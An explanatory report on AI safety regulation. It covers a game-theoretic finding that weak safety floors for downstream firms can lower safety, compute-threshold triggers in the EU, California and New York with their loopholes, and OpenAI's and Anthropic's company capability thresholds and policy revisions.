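The developer can keep contributing 0.25 and earn 0.1875 as before, or it can contribute nothing and let the specialist reach the floor alone. If it contributes nothing, it has no costs and receives half the revenue, 0.5 × θ, which is more than 0.1875 once the floor θ exceeds 0.375. The specialist accepts this as long as it doesn't lose money, and it breaks even when the floor is 0.50. With a higher floor, the developer has to contribute just enough to keep the specialist in the market. In the table, a firm that exactly breaks even is assumed to take part.

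| Floor for the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Above 2 | – | – | No product | 0 | 0 |

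Tightening the floor from 0.30 to 0.40 therefore lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The tighter rule backfires even though the unregulated product was already safer than the rule requires. Safety stays at 0.50 until the floor reaches 0.375, drops to 0.375, and then rises with the floor, passing its old level once the floor is above 0.50.

At a threshold of 0.40, an inspector who looked only at the specialist would think the rule had succeeded, because the specialist complies and has raised its own safety work from 0.25 to 0.40. The loss comes from the developer, which the rule doesn't cover.

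With the fixed fines described earlier, tightening backfired when the standard became so strict that firms chose not to comply. In this model, floors that are slightly too lenient cause the harm, and a regulator can fix this by raising the floor further.

The developer gains from almost any floor that binds only the specialist. At a floor of 1.00, the developer's payoff is more than double its payoff without regulation, while the specialist earns nothing. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to support rules that apply only to the firms using their models.

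### How general the effect is

An early draft of the paper includes an example with the same costs and a floor of 0.49. In this example, the firms don't have to split revenue evenly. They learn about the rule and then agree on the split that gives them the highest combined payoff. The developer gets about 88 percent of the revenue and contributes 0.245. The floor still backfires, but only very slightly, with final safety at 0.49 instead of 0.50.

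Renegotiating the split can prevent a backfire. At a floor of 0.40, the developer does better by contributing than by free-riding if its share is slightly less than 40 percent. Final safety then stays at 0.50, and the firms' combined payoff is 0.37, compared with 0.24 under the even split. By this calculation, backfiring starts at a floor of about 0.44 instead of 0.375. But the developer would earn 0.16 instead of 0.20, so it might not agree to the new split unless the specialist compensated it another way.

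Floors can still backfire when the firms bargain. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares in the full game, using three rules for how the firms might reach a deal, and found that some floors backfired under all three.

If the firms can't renegotiate, the range of harmful floors depends on how they split the revenue. When the developer receives 20 percent, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 are harmful. When it receives 80 percent, the range widens to about 0.30 to 0.50. A developer with a larger share does more of the safety work before a floor is set, so it can cut back more afterward.

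The paper's main theorem covers the full game with one specialist. Write each firm's cost as a × (performance)² + b × (safety)² + 2k × performance × safety, where k measures how much work on one makes the other more expensive. Let p and q be the revenue from a unit of performance and a unit of safety. If both firms receive some revenue and each of them satisfies

k < min(√(ab), a × q / p, b × p / q)

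then at least one floor for the specialist backfires. The condition ensures that both firms would invest in safety as well as performance without any regulation. If a, b, p and q all equal 1, it means only that k must be below 1.

A small change to the earlier example shows why the result is so general. Suppose the floor is 0.49 and the developer cuts its contribution from 0.25 to 0.23. Without the floor, final safety would fall to 0.48, but the specialist now has to bring it up to 0.49. The developer saves almost 0.01 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue, because the specialist makes up half of the cut. Before the floor, the developer had chosen the contribution at which a small cut would save about as much as it lost, so cutting becomes profitable once the specialist has to replace part of the cut.

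As printed, the theorem places the harmful floor just below the developer's unregulated contribution. This looks like a mistake, and the floor should probably be just below the unregulated safety of the final product. In the example, the developer contributes 0.25, and a floor below that would have no effect because the specialist always adds 0.25 by itself. The paper's simulation also places the drop just below the final level of 0.50.

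Adding performance back to the model doesn't change the turning point in this example. If customers value performance as much as safety and k is zero, the developer still stops investing in safety at a floor of 0.375. But the specialist now also earns income from performance, so it can do all the safety work until the floor reaches 0.75.

The early draft proved that backfiring is widespread only for the game without performance, and relied on simulations for the rest. The revision of June 2025 added the proof for the full game. Laufer describes the same two main findings, on backfiring and on the benefits of regulating both firms, in an essay about the published version, Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*

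### Floors for both firms

The second finding is that rules for both firms can raise safety and make both better off, even though rules only remove options. Without regulation, both firms contribute less to safety than would be best for them jointly, because an extra unit brings in 1 in revenue but the firm that pays for it receives only half. Together they would earn the most if each contributed 0.50, for a final safety level of 1.00.

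They could promise each other to do this, but the promise wouldn't hold. Once the developer has contributed 0.50, the specialist earns more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it promised. The developer expects this, so it doesn't contribute 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device because it lets each firm rely on the other to do its part.

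| Floor for the developer | Floor for the final product | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

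A floor that applies only to the developer never backfires, because the specialist acts after the developer and can't make the developer's work unnecessary. A floor of 0.40 produces final safety of 0.65 when it applies to the developer and 0.40 when it applies to the specialist.

Regulating both firms can still make the product less safe if the developer's floor is too low. For example, with floors of 0.10 for the developer and 0.45 for the specialist, the developer cuts its contribution to 0.10, and safety falls below its original level. A developer floor of 0.25 would prevent this. The developer already meets that level without regulation, so the floor wouldn't require it to contribute more than it does in the unregulated market, but it would stop the developer from cutting its contribution below 0.25 when the specialist is regulated.

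The second theorem states that floors slightly above the unregulated levels raise both payoffs, provided that costs meet a similar condition and that work on safety doesn't make performance too much cheaper. If it does, the firms may already have reason to invest in both safety and performance, and further requirements could improve safety without increasing their profits.

A contract might achieve the same result without a regulator. The specialist could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had reached an agreed level of safety. Laufer and colleagues allow only a fixed split of revenue and leave other contracts to future work. If firms can write such contracts and check compliance, they have less need for regulation as a commitment device, and free-riding becomes harder.

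### How much depends on the assumptions

A safety floor can backfire only if customers pay for safety. If they pay nothing for it, unregulated safety is zero and no floor can reduce it. If they pay a fifth as much as in the example, the range of harmful floors falls from 0.375–0.50 to 0.075–0.10, and almost any serious requirement would be above it. A hospital will pay for software that makes fewer mistakes in patients' notes, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other people from using the underlying model in a cyberattack. The backfire result is therefore more relevant to ordinary product faults than to harm to outsiders, where the market provides little safety that a weak rule could reduce.

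The backfire also depends on the specialist, the firm the rule covers, obeying the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.40 and the developer contributes nothing. The specialist earns 0.04 by complying, but would earn 0.0625 before penalties by ignoring the floor and adding its usual 0.25. It complies only if the expected penalty is above 0.0225, or about 11 percent of its revenue at that floor. If it could ignore the rule without penalty, the developer couldn't count on it to fill the gap and would go back to contributing 0.25.

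Laufer and colleagues also assume that everyone can observe the true level of safety. But a product can meet a limit in a test without meeting it in use, as the diesel cars did. If the specialist made up for the developer's lost work by improving only the test results, actual safety would fall further than the game predicts.

In the game, a unit of safety from the developer counts exactly as much as one from the specialist, and this assumption may matter most. Laufer himself writes in Fast Company Middle East that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the underlying model. If a product were only as safe as the weaker of the two contributions, the specialist couldn't make up for a developer that did nothing, so the developer couldn't free-ride without losing the sale. Real products probably fall between these two cases. A software company can add human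 review to catch errors but can't retrain a model it has no access to. The game also assumes that adapting a model never makes it less safe, although Laufer and colleagues note that it can in practice.

The theorems cover one developer and one specialist, and competition could change the outcome. A specialist whose payoff has dropped from 0.188 to 0.040 would want to switch to another developer that still contributed 0.25. Developers that free-ride therefore lose customers when there are many capable developers, but customers can't switch if one firm has a model that nobody else can match.

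When one developer supplies several markets, a weak safety floor in one can reduce safety in the others. If the developer sells to three specialists, each with the same costs and revenue as before, and pays for its own safety work only once, then without regulation it contributes 0.75 and all three products reach 1.00. If a regulator sets a floor of 0.90 for one product, the developer's best response is to cut its contribution to 0.50. The regulated product falls to 0.90 and the two unregulated ones to 0.75. The developer still contributes something because it earns money in the two unregulated markets, but customers there lose more safety than customers of the regulated product.

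### Why the authors want stronger rules

Laufer and colleagues take the result as an argument for regulating AI. In their game, a floor above the unregulated level can't backfire as long as both firms stay in the market, and suitable floors for both firms can benefit customers and companies. They recommend requirements that exceed what the market already provides and that cover developers as well as specialists.

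Their recommendation depends on what "weak" means. In the essay, Laufer defines it as a floor at or below the level that firms would have reached without regulation. Readers could easily take the word more broadly in a headline such as PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (MichaelDickens, 2026) uses "weak" for light-touch rules that fall well short of an international ban on building superintelligent AI. Such rules could still demand more than companies now do, in which case the backfire theorem wouldn't apply. No formal reply to Laufer and colleagues seems to have appeared as of October 2026.

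The game supports regulating developers more strongly than it supports any particular level of strictness. A strict floor for the specialist alone also raises safety, but it leaves the specialist no profit, so the specialist would be driven out of the market if costs were slightly higher than the regulator expected. A modest floor for the developer removes the free-riding at little cost. However, the regulator must then judge a general model's safety separately from its uses, which is difficult when the developer can't foresee them all.

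Regulators would also struggle to tell whether a floor is weak in this sense, because they can't observe what firms would do without it. If the true unregulated level is 0.50 and the regulator believes it is 0.40, a floor of 0.45 looks like an improvement but makes the product less safe. A floor that starts low and is tightened later could pass through the harmful range, unless the developer already has duties of its own.

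Nobody has yet measured this effect under an actual AI law. Laufer writes that the game is not a measure of any existing law and that policymakers can't use it to choose between liability, audits and taxes. The EU's AI Act, which places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models and on firms that build applications, could eventually provide a test. Researchers would need to know how much safety work developers did before and after their customers came under the rules, and whether developers that sold mainly to regulated industries cut back more than others.

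## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

A law that places duties on the developers of advanced AI has to define which models count as advanced. The European Union, California and New York all use training-compute thresholds, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

### The triggers

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total (European Commission, *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026). The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. It may contest the presumption by providing evidence that the model is less capable. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), adding safeguards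 doesn't exempt the developer from these duties.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher and adds a threshold for the developer's size. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Publish information about each new model |
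| California's SB 53, large developers | More than 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports |

The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a very capable model and still be exempt. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large developer can't avoid those duties by training its model in a small subsidiary.

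Most companies adapt models that someone else trained. In the EU, a company that does this takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This rule comes from European Commission guidelines, which are not legally binding but are the basis for the Commission's enforcement. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the company normally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model was above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the company takes on all the duties for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company that can't find out how much compute the original used applies a fixed figure instead, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk.

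The one-third rule is more lenient for larger models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, another company could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP without reaching a third. That is nine times the EU's threshold for a new model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, so lawmakers looked for something that developers could measure. Researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably as training compute increases, a pattern known as scaling laws. For many large language models, training compute is approximately

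C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's line. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10^25 and crosses it.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy, but values it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can easily estimate. They can do this before training starts because they have to reserve the chips in advance. By the Commission's method, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

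The link between training compute and capability has since weakened. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Models can reach better answers by using more compute on each request. Developers can connect a modest model to tools and memory so it can carry out longer tasks. They can also compress capabilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware.

A fall in training compute is not by itself evidence that a developer is avoiding a threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch attributes the drop to OpenAI getting better returns from additional training on reasoning than from a larger initial training run. OpenAI would also have gained little by trying to avoid a threshold, because GPT-5 was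 probably still well above the EU's and California hadn't yet enacted its own.

### Four gaps and their remedies

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four ways a developer could get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. Its American example is the threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the same questions arise under the newer laws.

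Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. If a law counted only the initial training run, a developer could stop just below the threshold and call the rest fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They base this on a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable is about 2 percent, which takes 14.4 percent more compute. Lighter fine-tuning would stay exempt, sparing the many small developers who adapt open models. But they also cite research in which 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute greatly improved performance on some tasks, so a 15 percent rule could miss important changes.

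The EU and California go further by counting a developer's own fine-tuning towards the total. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that California's count also includes reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. In the EU, anything a developer builds from the same initial training run counts as the same model, so selling an update under a new name doesn't restart the count.

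Model reuse is harder to deal with. In its best-known form, distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten, although savings vary widely. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the law could either cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for models built through reuse, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

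The Commission later adopted neither. Under its guidelines, developers count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they throw away, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generating data with it takes 1 × 10^24, and training the student takes 4 × 10^24. The student's counted total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. Counting the teacher's training would create the opposite problem, because even a tiny student of a large model would exceed the threshold.

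Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing the training. The enlarged model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch, which saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute in the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos review. They propose a lower threshold for expanded models, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train the reused parameters, so a developer can't stay below the current threshold by counting the two stages separately. But a model that stays below it because expansion saved compute is still not covered.

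None of these laws counts inference compute, which a model uses to answer requests after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual inference compute would then count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

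That remedy is the least practical of the four. Customers can often choose how long a model works on a request, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The conversion rate between inference and training compute also varies by task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and programming, heavy inference could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which could bring hundreds of smaller models under review. They add that heavy inference makes every request more expensive, which limits how far a company can use it to avoid a threshold.

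### Designating models below the line

The AI Act addresses all four gaps more generally by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, the quality of its training data and how many businesses and people use it. SB 53 gives no Californian agency a similar power.

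This power lets the Commission deal with a distilled or expanded model without predicting every technique in advance. But a developer whose model is below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone, so the Commission or its panel has to find the model first. The duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision, whereas they apply to a model above the threshold as soon as it crosses. Staying below the threshold can therefore still delay the duties, perhaps for much of the model's commercial life.

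Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that some unreleased models may also fall under the Act. This would make it harder for a firm to keep a powerful teacher model in-house and sell only its student models.

### How to detect avoidance

To measure bunching, economists count the products at each value of the regulated quantity and fit a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out those near the threshold. The curve estimates how many products there would be at each value without the rule. If firms are responding to the threshold, there will be more products than expected on its favourable side and fewer on the other.

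The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee used this method to study Japanese fuel-economy rules, which set easier targets for heavier cars. The targets changed in steps, so a manufacturer whose car was slightly too light for an easier target could add weight instead of improving the engine. Ito and Sallee found large numbers of cars just above the weights at which the targets changed. When the government moved the steps, the clusters of cars moved too, which is strong evidence that the rules caused them. Ito and Sallee estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of Japanese cars heavier in response, by an average of 110 kilograms. The extra weight increased fuel use, which the rules were meant to reduce, and made the cars more dangerous to others in a collision.

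AI models face lighter rules below the threshold, so avoidance would produce a cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP and a gap just above it. No comparable study of AI models seems to exist as of October 2026, and one would be difficult to do because there are far fewer large AI models than the thousands of car models with officially recorded weights in Japan. If 12 models would normally fall just below the line and researchers counted 18, an excess that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

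A cluster of models just below the threshold would also be hard to detect. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and an error of a factor of two would be enough to hide the cluster. Developers' own figures are more precise, but the Commission allows an error of 30 percent, so the actual compute behind a reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The notifications the Commission receives wouldn't reveal the cluster either, because they come from developers above the threshold.

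Even a clear cluster of models just below the threshold wouldn't show whether risk had fallen, because some developers might have trained weaker models and others might have distilled equally capable ones.

### What a lower line would do

A developer has a reason to stay below a line when the capability it gives up is worth less than the cost of compliance. Suppose it would prefer to train a model with compute C, the line is L, and each tenfold increase in compute adds v to its profits. Staying below the line costs it

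v × log₁₀(C / L)

If complying would cost K, the developer stays below whenever

C < L × 10^(K / v)

For example, if compliance costs $20 million and a tenfold increase in compute is worth $100 million, then K / v is 0.2, and developers who had planned to exceed the threshold by less than about 58 percent stay below it instead. Developers planning larger models comply, because shrinking those models to fit under the threshold would lose them more than $20 million.

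Lowering the threshold also lowers this range. A developer planning a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would stay below a threshold of 10^25, at a cost of about $8 million. If the threshold were 10^24, staying below it would cost $108 million, so the developer would train the model as planned and comply. But developers planning models just above 10^24 FLOP would then have a reason to stay below the threshold.

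Whether avoidance grows depends on how many models developers plan near each threshold and how much they value extra compute. The next table assumes that developers plan 20 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and 40 between 10^24 and 10^25, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In the last row, a tenfold increase in compute is worth only $40 million to developers in the lower range.

| Line | Models planned above it | Models that stay below to avoid duties | Models that comply |
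|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 10^24 | 60 | 8 | 52 |
| 10^24, extra compute worth less to smaller developers | 60 | 20 | 40 |

In both cases, lowering the threshold more than doubles the number of models that comply. The share of planned models that avoid it falls from 20 percent to 13 percent in the first case and rises from 20 percent to 33 percent in the second. If developers had planned only 20 models in the lower range, and extra compute were still worth $100 million, the number avoiding the threshold would stay at 4.

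Making the duties heavier without moving the threshold has a clearer effect, which is that more firms stay below it. If compliance cost $40 million, the number of firms staying below 10^25 FLOP would double to 8.

The four gaps can matter more than where the threshold is set. Suppose distillation and similar techniques let a developer recover four fifths of the profit it would lose by staying below the threshold. A tenfold cut in compute would then cost it only $20 million, the same as compliance, so nearly all of the 20 developers planning models between 10^25 and 10^26 would stay below. They would keep most of their models' capability and avoid all the duties. As with the diesel test, making the measurement harder to game would reduce risk more than tightening the threshold.

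### How many models the lines cover

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number will grow. They assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training released models. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

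| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

In April 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and 2 with more than 10^26, according to Epoch AI counts cited by Kumar and Manning. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens more models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

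Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90 percent intervals. This check offers only limited support, because they built the method using data from the same years. Their data also leave out many less prominent AI models, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. However, some of the models they count will never be sold in Europe or America.

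The growing numbers have led to calls to update the EU's threshold. Raising it would make it laxer but let the Commission concentrate on fewer models. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

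The last row of the table shows an alternative threshold, tied to the largest model trained so far. It covers a roughly constant number of models, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But the threshold would rise with the frontier, so a model dangerous enough to regulate in 2026 could fall below it by 2028 while being just as capable. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its lead over others. A moving threshold would also be hard for companies to plan around, since one company's training run could change another's duties. Kumar and Manning suggest holding the threshold constant for a period such as three months.

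### Compute as a first filter

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In his veto message, he asked whether the law should evaluate a system's actual risks, regardless of cost and compute. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

A compute threshold is worth keeping as a first filter. Testing every model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive, and most models plainly don't need it. A compute threshold can cheaply pick out a manageable group for closer examination before training is complete. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP also rarely catches small developers, because a training run of that size costs roughly $100 million by the estimate that Pistillo and Villalobos use. The AI Act gives its own threshold a similar role. Recital 111, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls it an "initial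 threshold" to be adjusted over time and supplemented with measures of capability.

Classification errors under a compute threshold matter less when someone can correct them. In the EU, a developer can contest the classification of a harmless model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it. California's threshold is easier to avoid because it is higher and nobody can extend the rules to an individual model below it.

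Ansari also wants to keep compute thresholds, but only alongside controls on how companies run their models after training, such as monitoring requests. He finds that 15 of the 20 controls he reviews rely on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself, and controls at a cloud company don't work on a model running on someone's own computer. Duties that apply during training or before release may be the last practical chance to reduce the risk from those models.

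## Company capability thresholds: what happened when models reached them

California and New York require large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer writes its own. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, adopted such thresholds before any law required them. Both have since built models that reached a threshold or came too close for the company to rule it out.

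### How a company threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at Critical creates a new kind of risk.

| Area | High | Critical |
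|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a goal |
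| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at High needs security controls during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI hadn't yet decided what those safeguards should be, so in all three areas it promised to halt further development until it had specified them.

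OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results alongside other evidence and can ask for deeper testing. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI itself sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

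A company can also change its own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development and procedures for updating the policy as features that companies' policies share. Companies need to update their policies because they write thresholds for models that don't exist yet, but they can also use an update to weaken a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

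Suppose halting development costs a company $50 million a week, and rewriting its promise to halt would cost it $200 million in lost trust. The company will keep a promise to halt for three weeks, which costs $150 million, but rewrite a promise to halt for ten weeks, which costs $500 million. If it then doesn't halt at all, the stricter promise produces less delay than the laxer one. A fixed fine has the same turning point. If the company still halts for part of the time, less of the benefit is lost, just as firms facing a variable fine still made some improvement.

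### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

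The policy was first seriously tested in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It added separate models, called classifiers, to detect and block dangerous exchanges. It also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model.

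Eight days before the release, Anthropic had put version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) into effect. Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required Anthropic to protect a model's weights, the values it learned in training, from theft by employees with access to the systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that a company shouldn't lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

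Opus 4 therefore had stronger protection than earlier Claude models, but weaker than the policy's previous version would have required. The size of that gap depends on how likely employees are to steal a model, which outsiders can't easily estimate.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors, the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks adequate safeguards. The policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, some of them with external review.

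Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement of the new version. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly on AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. One company might also be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more capable models alone, since protecting a model from the most capable state hackers would probably require government help. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace.

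Unclear test results are a weak reason to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic had the same problem with Opus 4 and solved it by assuming that the model might be over the threshold. The difficulty of the safeguards is a better reason, because a company that can't achieve the required protection, however much it spends, would have to leave the market to keep its promise. But the original promise would also have mattered most in that situation.

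Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that he understood the change but worried about losing fixed thresholds. Without them, he argued, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic has revised the policy more often since then. The changelog in version 3.4 lists four versions in the 20 months from September 2023 to May 2025, and five in less than five months from February to July 2026. The dates alone don't show whether the later revisions weakened the policy. Frequent revision can correct mistakes, as Hirschman argued about policymaking in general, but it also makes the policy less useful as a promise about future models.

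In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Under Anthropic's current policy, outsiders have to judge whether a long, technical argument about risk is correct, whereas under the original they could have asked whether the company had put the promised safeguards in place.

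### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI added its own exception for competition in April 2025. If another developer releases a system that has High or Critical capability but lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

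The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards achieve less when attackers can go elsewhere. Suppose 100 attackers try to misuse OpenAI's model and its safeguards stop 90 of them, so ten succeed. Now a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 30 percent of attackers. The 90 whom OpenAI stopped try the rival's model and 63 of them succeed, bringing the total number of successful attackers to 73.

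OpenAI's safeguards still prevent some harm, though much less than before. If OpenAI weakened them so that they stopped only 50 attackers, 50 would succeed with its model and another 35 with the rival's, for a total of 85. In this example, the condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from weakening its safeguards, unless it decides that a rise from 73 to 85 isn't meaningful. Nobody else has to agree with that decision, so the clause works as intended only if OpenAI judges honestly.

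A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to say publicly when this factor changes the result.

OpenAI doesn't cite the clause in its published accounts of Astra, the first model it rated Critical. It claims that the model's safeguards are sufficient on their own.

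### Treating models as High

OpenAI has sometimes applied safeguards before it was sure a model needed them. In late 2025, it announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach its High threshold in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that area.

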